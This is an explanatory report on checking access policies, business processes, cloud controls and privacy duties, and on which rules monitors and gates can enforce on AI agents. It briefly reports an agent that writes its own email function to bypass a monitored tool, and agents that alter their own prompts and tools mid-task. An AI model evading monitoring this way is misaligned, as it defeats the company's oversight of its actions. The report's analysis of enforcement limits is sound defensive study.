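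In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues give the example of two access policies for a university course. The first lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova, the paper's analysis tool, shows that the second policy allows everything the first does and more, though it might look like a shorter way to write the first. Under the second policy, students can also open the class roster, and anyone who is neither a student nor an assistant can read the whole folder, including the answers.

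IAM rules may contain wildcards, as in "every file whose name begins with cs240/". Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, the same class as Harrison and colleagues' question for systems that can't create anything. In practice, Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions in less than 160 milliseconds. Customers were then using it many millions of times a day, and Torlak puts the current figure at a billion. This is strong evidence that the rules people actually write are usually much easier to check than the worst case. Zelkova is sound but not complete, so unlike Cedar's analysis it can raise a false alarm.

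Customers particularly want to know whether a policy makes their data public. IAM has no concept of "public", so Amazon had to define it before a solver could check for it. Under one part of the definition, a policy is public if it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). People had to choose that number, just as they had to decide what "fairly" means in rule 6.

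### What the proof assumes

The proof covers the rules as written and the data types in the schema. *Cedar* gives an example in which changing the schema alone breaks a proof. One version of a policy has a single rule for a list of two actions, and the other has a separate rule for each action. The two versions are equivalent until someone declares a new action as a subtype of one of those actions. The single rule then also covers the new action, but the separate rules don't.

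A schema can also be wrong from the start. Vatsa and colleagues, whose system has language models write Cedar policies, imagine a musician who wants to share a new album with her band. If the schema stores each user's role as a text field, a rule for "band member" lets in the members of every band. Later checks can't catch the mistake because they all use the same schema. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) observes that static analysis can't decide whether a valid policy captures what the organization intended. Rule 1 has a similar gap. It is meant to stop people from committing fraud, but it only limits accounts, so Kim could get around it by using two accounts.

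The proof also doesn't show that the data is true when the request arrives. If someone has wrongly marked a fake vendor as approved, Cedar will allow an order to that vendor, and the proof that orders go only to vendors marked as approved will still be correct. The application has to supply even the current time if a rule refers to it.

Cedar also keeps no memory of earlier requests. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) call it "stateless by design" in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. The application can partly make up for this by storing history as data. Suppose the company adopts the looser version of rule 1, under which a manager may hold both powers but not use them on the same vendor. The application could record who created each vendor in a field called `createdBy`, and a Cedar rule could forbid that person to approve payments to that vendor. A solver can then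 prove that no other rule overrides the ban. For the daily cap in rule 4, the application would have to keep the running total and send it with every request.

The application must also send Cedar every record that the rules or the data refer to. All of Cedar's analyses assume that these records are present, and Torlak warns that nearly all interesting properties can fail without this assumption. Suppose Kim asks to approve a payment to a vendor that Kim created, and the application leaves out the vendor's record. Cedar can't look up `createdBy`, so the forbid rule produces an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores rules that produce errors when it makes its decision. The rule that permits Approvers to approve payments still applies, so Cedar lets Kim approve the payment.

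## Checking business processes and cloud systems for compliance

Cedar decides one request at a time, but many policies concern the order of steps in a process. A proof about who may approve payments doesn't show that approval comes before payment. To check that, a company can model the process before putting it into practice and have a program test every path through the model against the company's obligations. Researchers call this compliance by design. In *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, Guido Governatori presents one such program, Regorous. He argues that the usual alternative, hard-coding checks into existing systems, soon produces so many checks that they become very hard to maintain as laws and business practices change.

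### A purchasing process with a fault

A process model consists of tasks and connectors. Some connectors offer a choice, so only one branch happens. Others start several branches at once, and the tasks on different branches can then happen in any order. Suppose the purchasing company draws its ordering process like this:

1. Draft the order.
2. Check the amount. If it is above 5,000 euros, get a manager's approval.
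3. If the supplier has raised its price, update the order.
4. Send the order.

There are two choices, so there are four paths. Someone first labels each task with the facts it makes true. The program then follows a path one task at a time and updates the facts. After each task it works out which obligations have come into force and whether the company has met or broken them. Rule 3 becomes an obligation that comes into force when an order exceeds 5,000 euros, and the company must meet it before the order goes out. Here is a path that breaks it:

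| Task | Facts afterwards | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the order | 4,800 euros, no approval | Not in force |
| Check the amount | 4,800 euros, no approval | Not in force |
| Update the order | 5,300 euros, no approval | In force, approval missing |
| Send the order | 5,300 euros, no approval, sent | Broken |

(The amounts are only for illustration. The model just records whether the order is above 5,000 euros.)

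A similar fault occurs on the path where a manager approves an order for 6,000 euros and the price then rises to 7,000. But the program will report this fault only if the person who labelled "update the order" noted that a new price cancels the old approval. Swapping steps 2 and 3 fixes both paths.

### Kinds of obligation

Rule 3 is what Governatori calls an achievement obligation, because the company must reach a certain state at least once before a deadline. A maintenance obligation must hold at every step of some period. For example, an Australian telecommunications code forbids suppliers from taking credit action over a disputed sum while they know the customer's complaint is still under investigation. The code also has obligations that must be met at a single moment, such as acknowledging a complaint immediately when the customer phones.

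Some achievement obligations can be met early. Australian law allows people to report certain movements of cash at any time before they happen, but a supplier can't acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. Whoever encodes rule 3 has to decide whether an approval that a manager gave before anyone drafted the order should count. Obligations can also remain in force after their deadlines. If the purchasing company misses the deadline in rule 5, it still has to delete the data.

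Many laws and contracts also specify what happens after a breach. Governatori's language, Formal Contract Logic, handles this with a chain of obligations. If the company had to report any unapproved order to its finance director, the rule would look roughly like this, leaving out the labels for the type of each obligation:

above_5000 ⇒ approved ⊗ reported

The company must get approval for any order above 5,000 euros. If it sends an order without approval, it must report the order, and the rules could add a penalty for failing to report. Regorous accepts a path if the company has met or compensated for every obligation on it. This suits a contract with a late fee, but it is risky for rule 3. A process that routinely sent unapproved orders and then reported them would pass the check, so someone has to decide whether reporting makes up for the missing approval.

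Governatori tested Regorous in 2012 on the complaint-handling part of the telecommunications code, working with a company that had to follow it. The text became 176 rules, with 90 different achievement obligations but only 11 maintenance obligations. The company had no formal process models, so its experts helped draw them. Regorous found several places where the existing processes would break the new code, including some the company's analysts hadn't known about. This is encouraging, but it is only one trial, conducted by the tool's developer.

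### Why testing every path is hard

The largest process in the trial had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and Regorous took about 40 seconds to check it on a laptop. Eleven of the decisions had two branches and one had three, which makes 6,144 combinations if the choices are independent and each is made once. Ten more two-way decisions would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. If the running time grew in proportion, the check would take more than 11 hours.

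Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen show in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* that this growth is probably unavoidable in general. Even for processes without loops or compensation, checking whether every path complies is coNP-complete, and checking whether at least one does is NP-complete. As with the PSPACE-complete problems in access control, known methods can take exponential time, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. Checking a single path is quick, so the difficulty comes from the number of paths.

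The proof for "every path" takes the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is always true and turns it into a business process. The formula combines yes/no facts with "and", "or" and "not", and it must be true whatever the facts are. For each fact, the process has a choice between a task that makes it true and a task that makes it false. After all the choices, a final task triggers a single obligation to make the formula true. Every path complies exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast compliance checker would also solve the logic problem fast, which nobody knows how to do.

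Colombo Tosatto and colleagues attribute the difficulty of checking compliance to conditional obligations with deadlines, but a later paper narrows down the cause. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) gives a fast method for checking every path of a process without loops if the trigger, deadline and requirement of each obligation are single facts. Rule 3 fits, since its trigger is "above 5,000", its deadline is "sent" and its requirement is "approved". The check becomes slow when an obligation combines facts, as in "approved by a manager, or by two buyers if the vendor is an old one and the price hasn't changed".

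Having only simple obligations doesn't make it easier to determine whether at least one path through a process complies. A program can show that every path complies by testing the obligations one by one, but a single compliant path has to satisfy all of them together. This matters less to a company that wants a guarantee, because it needs to know whether every path complies.

Some earlier tools gained speed by approximating. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues point out that two of them ignore the different sequences in which parallel tasks can happen. If the company asked for approval and sent the order on parallel branches, such a tool could miss the case where the order goes out first.

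### What researchers have tried

*Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* reviews 46 studies published up to September 2017. Model checking was the most common technique, used in 13 of them (28%). A model checker treats the process as a set of states with steps between them, and searches them all for a breach of a formula. If it finds a breach, it can return the path that led there.

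These formulas are usually written in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". It can easily express a rule such as "every order above 5,000 euros must be approved before it goes out". Governatori objects that temporal logic has no natural way to express permissions or compensation for a breach. The review treats the choice of language as unsettled and calls for studies that compare what the languages can express.

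All 46 studies checked the design of the process. Ten also covered monitoring or records of past runs, and only four connected their rules to processes that a computer could execute. Several listed runtime monitoring as future work. The review found no evidence that designing a process to be compliant had led to compliant runs. Hardly anyone had looked for such evidence, so the literature up to 2017 doesn't show whether compliance by design works.

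Only 21 of the studies translated real regulations, and none claimed to have formalized a whole law. In 41 studies, people had to do the translation by hand, and only six studies could handle a change in the law. The reviewers have since helped develop a Danish system that they say government bodies there now use widely. Its models list constraints between tasks and let caseworkers choose any order that satisfies them, which suits discretionary work better than a fixed sequence.

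### Cloud controls before and after deployment

In cloud computing, engineers often describe servers, storage and networks in text files called templates, and the provider's software builds the system from them. A program can therefore check the same files used to build the system, whereas a process diagram describes what actually happens only if staff follow it.

AWS divides its compliance controls into three kinds. A preventive control blocks a forbidden action. AWS's *Using controls to govern resources and monitor compliance* gives the example of a ban on acting as the "root user", the login with unrestricted powers. A proactive control checks a resource before AWS creates it, and could reject a template for a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read. A detective control looks for breaches in existing resources. One in AWS's *How controls work* detects unencrypted storage attached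 to a server.

In this report's terms, a preventive control is a gate, and a detective control is a runtime monitor that only reports. A proactive control is a static check on the template that runs at each deployment and can stop the deployment. The dashboard can show a detective control as "in violation", but it shows a preventive control only as "enforced" or "not enabled".

Companies often apply several kinds of control to the same rule. AWS's *Proactive controls* describes a company that already has a detective control to report public storage folders and another control to repair them automatically. It recommends adding a proactive control so that there are fewer breaches to find and repair.

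The proactive control can't replace the other two, partly because it checks only resources that someone deploys through a template. Systems also change after deployment, a problem engineers call configuration drift. AWS explains that a new set of accounts complies with the chosen rules at the start, but people later change things by accident, or on purpose in an emergency. For example, an engineer might make a folder public during an outage so that a partner can fetch a file, then forget to make it private again, and the template would still pass every check.

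Drift detection also has gaps. AWS Control Tower, the service that manages these controls, compares accounts with the rules that should apply to them, but AWS warns that the service doesn't detect every change to the underlying resources. A company therefore has to find out which changes its tools can detect before treating a report of no drift as evidence of compliance.

### Machine-readable evidence for auditors

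Drift is also a problem for outside auditors, because a configuration they inspected in spring may have changed by summer. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, long relied on extensive written documents and point-in-time assessments. In 2025 it began a pilot called FedRAMP 20x. According to *Automating the RMF*, a participant's report (Teuscher, 2025), the pilot replaces the traditional catalogue of controls with a set of "Key Security Indicators", and providers supply automated, machine-readable evidence and keep reporting after they are authorized.

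FedRAMP (2026) granted the first authorizations of the second pilot on 6 March 2026 and had authorized six more providers by 27 April. According to AWS, that pilot required automated validation for at least 70% of the indicators. FedRAMP concluded that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools, and that consistent machine-readable submissions made reviews much faster. On 24 June it released its consolidated rules for 2026 and schemas for the machine-readable files.

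A program can readily check some of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), such as those requiring providers to automate the testing of changes throughout deployment and to keep reviewing configurations for drift. Others need human judgment. One requires each user to have access only to the resources they need, and a program can list what a user can open but can't easily tell what the job requires. Another requires providers to review and demonstrate executive support for their security goals. Even if a file recorded the date of the last review in a valid format, an auditor would still have to judge whether the support was real. A preview version of the document allowed for this by having providers describe both the machine-based and other checks behind each indicator, and how often each one runs.

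The older certification route, called Rev5, is changing more slowly. More than 500 services have used it. Most commenters on a proposal for machine-readable Rev5 packages were deeply concerned about the work involved, so FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) limited the full requirement to the class with the highest security needs. New applicants in that class are expected to comply from 1 May 2027, and existing services at their first annual assessment after 1 November 2027. The other classes may submit mostly semi-structured text, but can no longer submit Word or Excel files.

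FedRAMP won't build the software to produce these files. It says doing so would take at least three to five times its current budget, and it is relying instead on industry and non-profit partners such as the OSCAL Foundation. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a set of formats from NIST, the US standards institute, for recording security controls, system plans and assessment results as structured data. The foundation helps providers adopt OSCAL, but FedRAMP says it will not dictate the structure of its partners' templates, so OSCAL seems to be one option among several.

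## The case for checking at run time

Engineers can check a template or a process diagram in advance because someone has written down what the system will do, but nobody can write that down for an agent that chooses its own steps. Researchers on runtime enforcement therefore start with a mechanism that watches the system as it acts, and ask which rules that mechanism can enforce no matter what the system does. They have studied this question since the 1980s and have proved many of their answers mathematically.

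### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. A property is the set of runs that meet some requirement. A safety property rules out a "bad thing", such as serving a customer ahead of someone who arrived earlier. A liveness property requires a "good thing" to happen eventually, such as every customer getting served.

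Let P be a property, σ a run and σ<sub>i</sub> the first i states of that run. Then P is

- a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that no continuation of σ<sub>i</sub> is in P;
- a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P.

A breach of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing can repair it afterwards. Rule 3 is a safety property. Once an order for 6,200 euros has gone out without approval, nothing the company does later makes that run compliant. "The company eventually pays every invoice" is a liveness property, because the company could still pay an unpaid invoice tomorrow, however old it is.

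Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "the company pays for every delivery, but never before the goods arrive". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains P. It allows the runs in P, plus extra runs that violate P but could at every point still have been continued in a way that satisfies it. The liveness property allows everything except those extra runs. The payment example splits into the safety property "no payment before the goods arrive" and the liveness property "every delivery eventually leads to a payment".

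### A monitor that can only stop the system

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program just before a breach. Firewalls and most of an operating system's access checks work this way.

A monitor has access to only one run, so the rule must be checkable on each run separately. The monitor also can't use information about future steps, so it can't allow a breach that a later step might correct, because the program might stop first. Finally, it must reject any unacceptable run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that it forbids something that happens at a definite point in a run and that no later step can correct.

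Rules about leaking information fail the first condition. Suppose the purchasing agent must not reveal one supplier's quote to another, and it emails supplier B an offer of 940 euros. Whether the offer reveals supplier A's quote depends on what the agent would have offered if A had quoted a different price, which a monitor cannot determine from a trace of the actual run. A compiler or theorem prover can analyze all possible runs, so static checking can sometimes guarantee compliance with such a rule when no monitor can.

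A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program first reads a file. The second state doesn't permit sending, so the monitor halts the program if the program tries to send. The rule prevents the leak, but it also stops messages that have nothing to do with the file.

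As another example, a monitor can make sure that after a customer pays, the seller's program does nothing except serve that customer. But it can't guarantee that the customer is served, because the program may stop first.

Even some safety properties can't be enforced at run time. One example is "nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource", because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. Halting would work if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds. The monitor must also detect every relevant step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all. This is harder with agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe one that writes its own helper function for sending email, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors.

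### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

Shutting down all purchasing because of one bad order would be drastic. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes how Ligatti and colleagues extended Schneider's model to "edit automata", monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. Researchers usually require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that it never misses a breach, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs unchanged.

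An edit automaton can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Take the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The automaton holds each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. Without a confirmation, the payment is never sent. In general, the automaton buffers actions until the trace as a whole complies, then releases them together. This works for any rule that an endless run satisfies exactly when it is compliant at infinitely many points along the way. Ligatti and colleagues call these renewal properties.

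However, the method assumes that the monitor can simulate an action without performing it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't do this with email, because the program may need a real reply before it can continue, and getting one requires sending the message. Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by what the monitor can do with them.

| Kind of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
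|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | The passing of time |

Writing an edit automaton by hand means working out every point at which it should step in. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* argues that people should only have to state the rule, and a program should derive the monitor from it. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) derives monitors this way for the safety rules of one expressive logic and proves them correct. One such rule is that a server must answer each request before accepting the next. A monitor can enforce it by dropping any further request until the server has answered.

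### Analysing or rewriting the program first

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with two methods applied before a program runs. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program in finite time. Rewriting changes the program so that it can no longer break the rule, for instance by adding a check before each write to memory.

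Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties of programs, which excludes some very simple rules. One example is the rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. A monitor only has to check each write. But a program might carry out any calculation and write to the boot sector only when the calculation ends. Deciding in advance whether the program obeys the rule would mean deciding whether the calculation ends, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. A practical static checker has to reject some harmless programs because it can't prove them harmless.

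Engineers can build a monitor by writing its checks into the program, so rewriting programs should be able to enforce every rule that a monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues found rules in Schneider's class that no rewriting could enforce, but no monitor could enforce those rules either. Schneider's class is therefore larger than the set of rules that monitors can enforce, which contains exactly the rules in the class that rewriting can also enforce.

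They also distinguish two reasons why a mechanism may fail. It may lack the computing power to use the information it has, in which case a different mechanism might succeed. Or it may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case no mechanism that observes the same events will do better. For the purchasing company, the second is probably more common. If employees can also place orders by phone, better analysis at the agent's gate will not enforce the daily cap, because those orders never pass through it.

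### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), deal with Schneider's clock problem by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of every request.

Both are safety properties. A monitor can't prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can enforce the first rule by blocking logins until enough time has passed.

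A monitor can't enforce a policy that requires delivery within three time units of a request. Suppose a request arrives and three time units pass. The run still complies because the delivery could come at any moment, so a transparent monitor must let the system continue. If the clock ticks again before the delivery, the policy is breached, and the monitor can't prevent the tick. Basin and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition of a safety property to require that every breach comes from an action the monitor can prevent. They show that a policy is enforceable if and only if it meets this stronger definition and a condition on computability.

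Rule 5 fails the stronger definition because its breach comes from the clock, when the thirtieth day ends.

Monitors often can't prevent changes to permissions either; they can only observe them. Suppose the personnel department moves Kim into the Approvers group, which can approve payments, while Kim can still create vendors. The purchasing gate can detect this change but not block it, so it can't enforce a rule that no account holds both powers. It can still enforce a rule that no account *uses* both, by refusing Kim's payment approvals.

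Basin and colleagues also found that a program can determine whether a rule is enforceable if a finite automaton can describe the rule, although the problem is PSPACE-complete. The problem is undecidable for context-free languages, a richer class that can express requirements such as matching every opening bracket with a closing one.

### Gates for irreversible actions

An agent's payments and emails take effect in the outside world and cannot be reliably reversed. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) examines the consequences for a gate that must decide on each action before it takes effect. The gate can store a limited amount of control information, some items of data such as names, and running totals. It can also query certain predicates, and Ray assumes for this part of the theory that the answers are always correct. The results change when a fallible language model supplies the answers.

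Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule permits at least one run, the rule is a safety property, and the gate has enough memory to tell which traces still comply. These conditions are sufficient because the gate can keep track of the trace and block any action that would make it non-compliant.

For the other direction, suppose a rule isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless run with no point of no return, meaning that after every step the agent could still comply. If the agent proposes the steps of this run one at a time, each step, together with the steps before it, is also the start of some compliant run, so a transparent gate has to allow it. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden run, which means it isn't sound.

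Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. A run that pays and then confirms is compliant, so the gate must allow the payment when the agent proposes it. If the confirmation never comes, the money is gone and the rule is broken. An edit automaton could enforce the rule only by holding back the payment, but the gate can't do this because it must decide at once. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't help either, because the substitute would either do the same thing as the payment and raise the same problem, or do something else and alter a compliant run.

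The company can often avoid the difficulty by rewriting the rule. If the confirmation must come *before* the payment, the rule becomes a safety property, like rule 3, which requires approval before the order goes out. A deadline for the confirmation would also make the rule a safety property, but a gate can't stop the deadline from passing.

Even a gate with unlimited memory can't enforce every safety property, because it must also be able to compute whether the next action is allowed. One example is the earlier rule that an agent may run only scripts that eventually stop. If the "bad thing" is starting a script that never stops, it happens at a definite moment, so the rule is a safety property. But no gate can recognise every such script before the agent runs it.

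### The daily cap, order by order

Rule 4 limits orders to 20,000 euros per vendor per day. It is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by keeping a daily running total for each vendor. If the agent proposes orders of 8,000, 9,000 and 4,000 euros to the same vendor in one day, the gate allows the first two and blocks the third, which would bring the total to 21,000 euros.

| Proposed order | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
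|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 euros | 0 | 8,000 | Allow |
| 9,000 euros | 8,000 | 17,000 | Allow |
| 4,000 euros | 17,000 | 21,000 | Block |

The blocked order has no effect outside the system, so the total stays at 17,000 euros. An order for 3,000 euros could still go out that day, because it would bring the total to exactly 20,000. On Wednesday, the agent could place the order for 4,000 euros, because the gate keeps a separate total for each date. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't tamper with.

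The order of the proposals affects which ones the gate allows. If the agent had asked for the 4,000 euros before the 9,000, the gate would have allowed the 4,000 and blocked the 9,000. The company might have preferred to keep room for a large, urgent order, but the gate decides on each proposal without information about later ones. Enforcing the cap therefore doesn't ensure that the agent spends the allowance well.

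### Can a rule ever block anything?

Before switching a rule on, a company would like to know whether the rule can ever block an action. If it can't, someone has probably made a mistake. For example, a rule meant to forbid emails after a user revokes access might never block any because its author forgot to define the event that records a revocation.

Ray shows that no program can determine, for every rule written in a language with two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, whether the rule can ever block an action. A machine with two such counters and a list of instructions can imitate any computer, and Ray turns each such machine into a rule. Each time the agent performs a certain ordinary action, the rule's internal state advances by one instruction, and the rule forbids the action that would bring the machine to its "halt" instruction. The rule can therefore block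 an action if and only if the machine halts, and no program can determine that for every machine.

Yet the gate can easily enforce this rule. For each action, it runs one of the machine's instructions and blocks the action if the machine would halt. So a rule can be easy to enforce at run time even when nobody can tell in advance whether it will ever block an action.

A company might have ordinary reasons to start using counters that can go down, such as letting a refund reduce the day's total. Most rules that use such counters are probably easy to analyse. The theorem shows only that no single tool can analyse all of them.

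Ray also describes a more limited language in which the question is decidable. Its counters only go up, each vendor or each vendor and day has separate counters, and a rule may compare a counter only with a fixed number. The language can express the daily cap, rules that require logging in before access, and rules that forbid sending anything after access has been revoked.

Two observations make the analysis possible. First, once a total has passed the cap, the exact figure no longer matters. For rule 4, in whole euros, the analysis has to distinguish the totals from 0 to 20,000 and can treat everything above that as a single case. Second, one vendor's total never affects another's. If the agent can break the cap with a thousand vendors, it can break it with one, so the analysis needs to consider only one. The problem is then in PSPACE, so some cases may still be slow to analyze.

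The comparison must be with a fixed number. The rule "The company may never order more from vendor A than from vendor B" compares two totals that only go up, but the gap between them can shrink as well as grow. Ray notes that comparing counters with each other can give them the full power of counters that go down, which makes the problem undecidable again.

### Policies on an agent's path

Kaptein and colleagues put such rules into a framework for a company with many agents. They treat each policy j as a function

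π<sub>j</sub>(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

whose inputs are the four kinds of information that a runtime check may need: the agent's registered details (A), its path so far (P), the proposed action (s*) and the shared record (Σ). The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function must give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision later. Depending on the results, the company's system lets the action through, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person) or blocks it.

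Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of action. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes violations less likely, but it isn't a policy in this sense because nothing happens if the agent ignores it.

Their eight sample policies use different inputs. The last column shows whether they think the company can check each policy before the agent starts its task.

| Policy | Inputs | Result | Before the task? |
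|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's definition is unchanged since registration | A | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Its purpose, risk class and owner are on file | A | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| It runs only during permitted hours | A | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| A classification step comes before any use of personal data | P, s* | 0 or 1 | No |
| A person approves external actions by high-risk agents | A, P, s* | 0 or 1 | No |
| Sensitive data does not leave the company | P, s*, Σ | Graduated | No |
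| No agent uses data from both sides of an information barrier | A, P, s*, Σ | 0 or 1 | No |
| The agent takes a limited number of steps | P | Graduated | No |

The entry for permitted hours looks wrong. The policy depends on the current time, which changes during the task and isn't one of the agent's registered details. An agent that may work until 17:00 would pass the check at 16:55 and could keep working all evening. The company needs to repeat the check before each action, and a gate can do that easily because it can block the action without controlling the time. The first policy has a similar weakness. Kaptein and colleagues warn that some agents can modify their own prompts and tools while they run, and a check at the start of the task would miss this.

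To combine the policies, they calculate

v = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − π<sub>n</sub>)

and describe v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That is true only if the violations are independent. Suppose ten policies each give 0.1. The formula gives about 0.65. But if all ten are reacting to the same doubt about the same recipient, the true probability could be as low as 0.1, and if no two violations can occur together, it is 1. This doesn't matter for policies that return only 0 or 1, since a single 1 makes v equal to 1. It does matter for graduated ones. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can add up to block an action that no single policy would block, and that the scores in their own implementation are still measures of severity and not tested probabilities.

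They also propose a budget for the whole company, which limits the expected number of tasks that end in violation. For each task, they count only the score at the final step because, they argue, it already reflects the whole path. That may not be true of their own sample policies. For example, the policy on sensitive data returns 0 unless the proposed action sends something outside. If the system lets an agent email a confidential file and the agent then finishes by saving a note, the email adds nothing to that policy's final score. A budget based on the highest score during the task would avoid this.

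### Does a rule about history need a runtime check?

Kaptein and colleagues conclude that any policy which depends on earlier steps "can only be enforced at runtime". As stated, this is too strong.

One of their examples is an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an external email. The company could prevent this by never giving an agent both permissions, which it could check in advance without watching what the agent does. It would also have to stop an agent that can read the database from passing data to one that can send email. Schneider made the general point in 2000 that a mechanism that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, though it may forbid harmless runs as well and, in the extreme case, forbids everything.

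Checking the looser version of rule 1, which only forbids using both powers on the same vendor, requires the history. Enforcing the strict version also enforces the looser one, but only if the company accounts for changes in who holds which power. Someone who created a vendor in March and moved to the payments team in April would never have held both powers at once, but could still approve a payment to that vendor. To close this gap, the company would have to refuse the transfer, or never let anyone who has had one power receive the other.

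A static ban on combining permissions rules out some legitimate work. A small company may not have enough staff to separate the powers completely, and an agent that compiles reports from customer data and emails them to clients can't do its job without both permissions. A static ban makes most sense when few legitimate tasks need the forbidden combination, or when a single breach would do serious harm.

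The other exception is a system whose steps are already fixed. Rule 3 depends on history, yet the company can prove in advance that a fixed ordering process obeys it. Schneider says a system proved to comply needs no runtime enforcement. He cites proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running it.

A rule about history needs a check at run time if the company wants to allow every compliant run and the agent is free to choose its own steps. Kaptein and colleagues make the broader claim that advance verification is impossible for agents because the same agent may behave differently each time. But a proof can cover every path through a process with many choices, so unpredictability alone doesn't prevent advance verification. The obstacle is that nobody has a complete and manageable list of the steps an agent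 might take.

Even then, the company can do part of the work in advance by verifying the gate, which is a much smaller program than the agent and follows fixed steps. If engineers prove that the gate never releases an order above 5,000 euros without a matching approval, and that no order can bypass it, then rule 3 holds whatever the agent does.

The company can also split a requirement and use a different method for each part, as Aceto and colleagues recommend. For example, one requirement might be that the company pays for every delivery, but never before the goods arrive. A gate can block early payments but can't ensure that every supplier eventually gets paid. A fixed monthly process that pays all outstanding invoices could ensure this, and the company can verify that process before it first runs.

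## Privacy law as a test of runtime enforcement

Privacy laws suit runtime checking because many of their duties depend on the order of events. For example, consent has to come before data is used, and data has to be deleted after a request. Researchers have written large parts of the GDPR and HIPAA, the US law on health information, as formulas that a program can check against a log.

### A formula for consent

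Most of the work on the GDPR uses metric first-order temporal logic. A formula in this logic describes a log of events, such as "the company used Ana's phone number for marketing", each with a time and details. The logic extends the temporal logic used for checking business processes so that formulas can set time limits ("metric") and cover every person and data item without naming them ("first-order").

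Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, give the example of a rule that any use of data must follow consent. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

```
ALWAYS FORALL item, person, purpose.
   uses(item, person, purpose) IMPLIES ONCE consent(person, purpose)
```

The formula requires that whenever the system uses a person's data item for any purpose, that person has consented to that purpose at the same time or earlier. "ONCE" covers the present and the whole past.

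That makes the formula too lenient. Suppose Ana, a sales contact at one of the purchasing company's suppliers, agrees to marketing emails in March and withdraws her consent in April. An email in May still satisfies the formula because she did consent once. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, deal with this by using another operator, SINCE. In the same notation, the condition becomes:

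```
(NOT revoke(person, purpose)) SINCE consent(person, purpose)
```

This is true only if Ana has consented and hasn't since withdrawn her consent, so the email in May breaks the rule. Their full rule also lets the company rely on a different legal ground, such as a contract, in which case her withdrawal makes no difference.

### When blocking is enough

Hublet and colleagues describe an enforcer, a program that receives reports of a system's actions and sends back commands. Much as in Khoury and Hallé's scheme, the enforcer can block events that are suppressible, trigger those that are causable, and only observe the rest. Whether an action is suppressible depends on how engineers built the system, so it can vary between companies. Data use is suppressible if the application asks for permission before each use. Deletion is causable if the database lets the enforcer delete individual items.

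The enforcer only needs to block actions to enforce the consent rule, because a system that does nothing can't break it. Each time the application tries to use Ana's data, the enforcer checks the log for her consent and blocks the use if it isn't there.

Rule 5 is different because a system that does nothing will eventually break it. As a formula, it is roughly:

```
request(item, person) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30 days] delete(item)
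```

Blocking alone therefore can't enforce the rule, but if deletion is causable, the enforcer can delete the data itself before the deadline.

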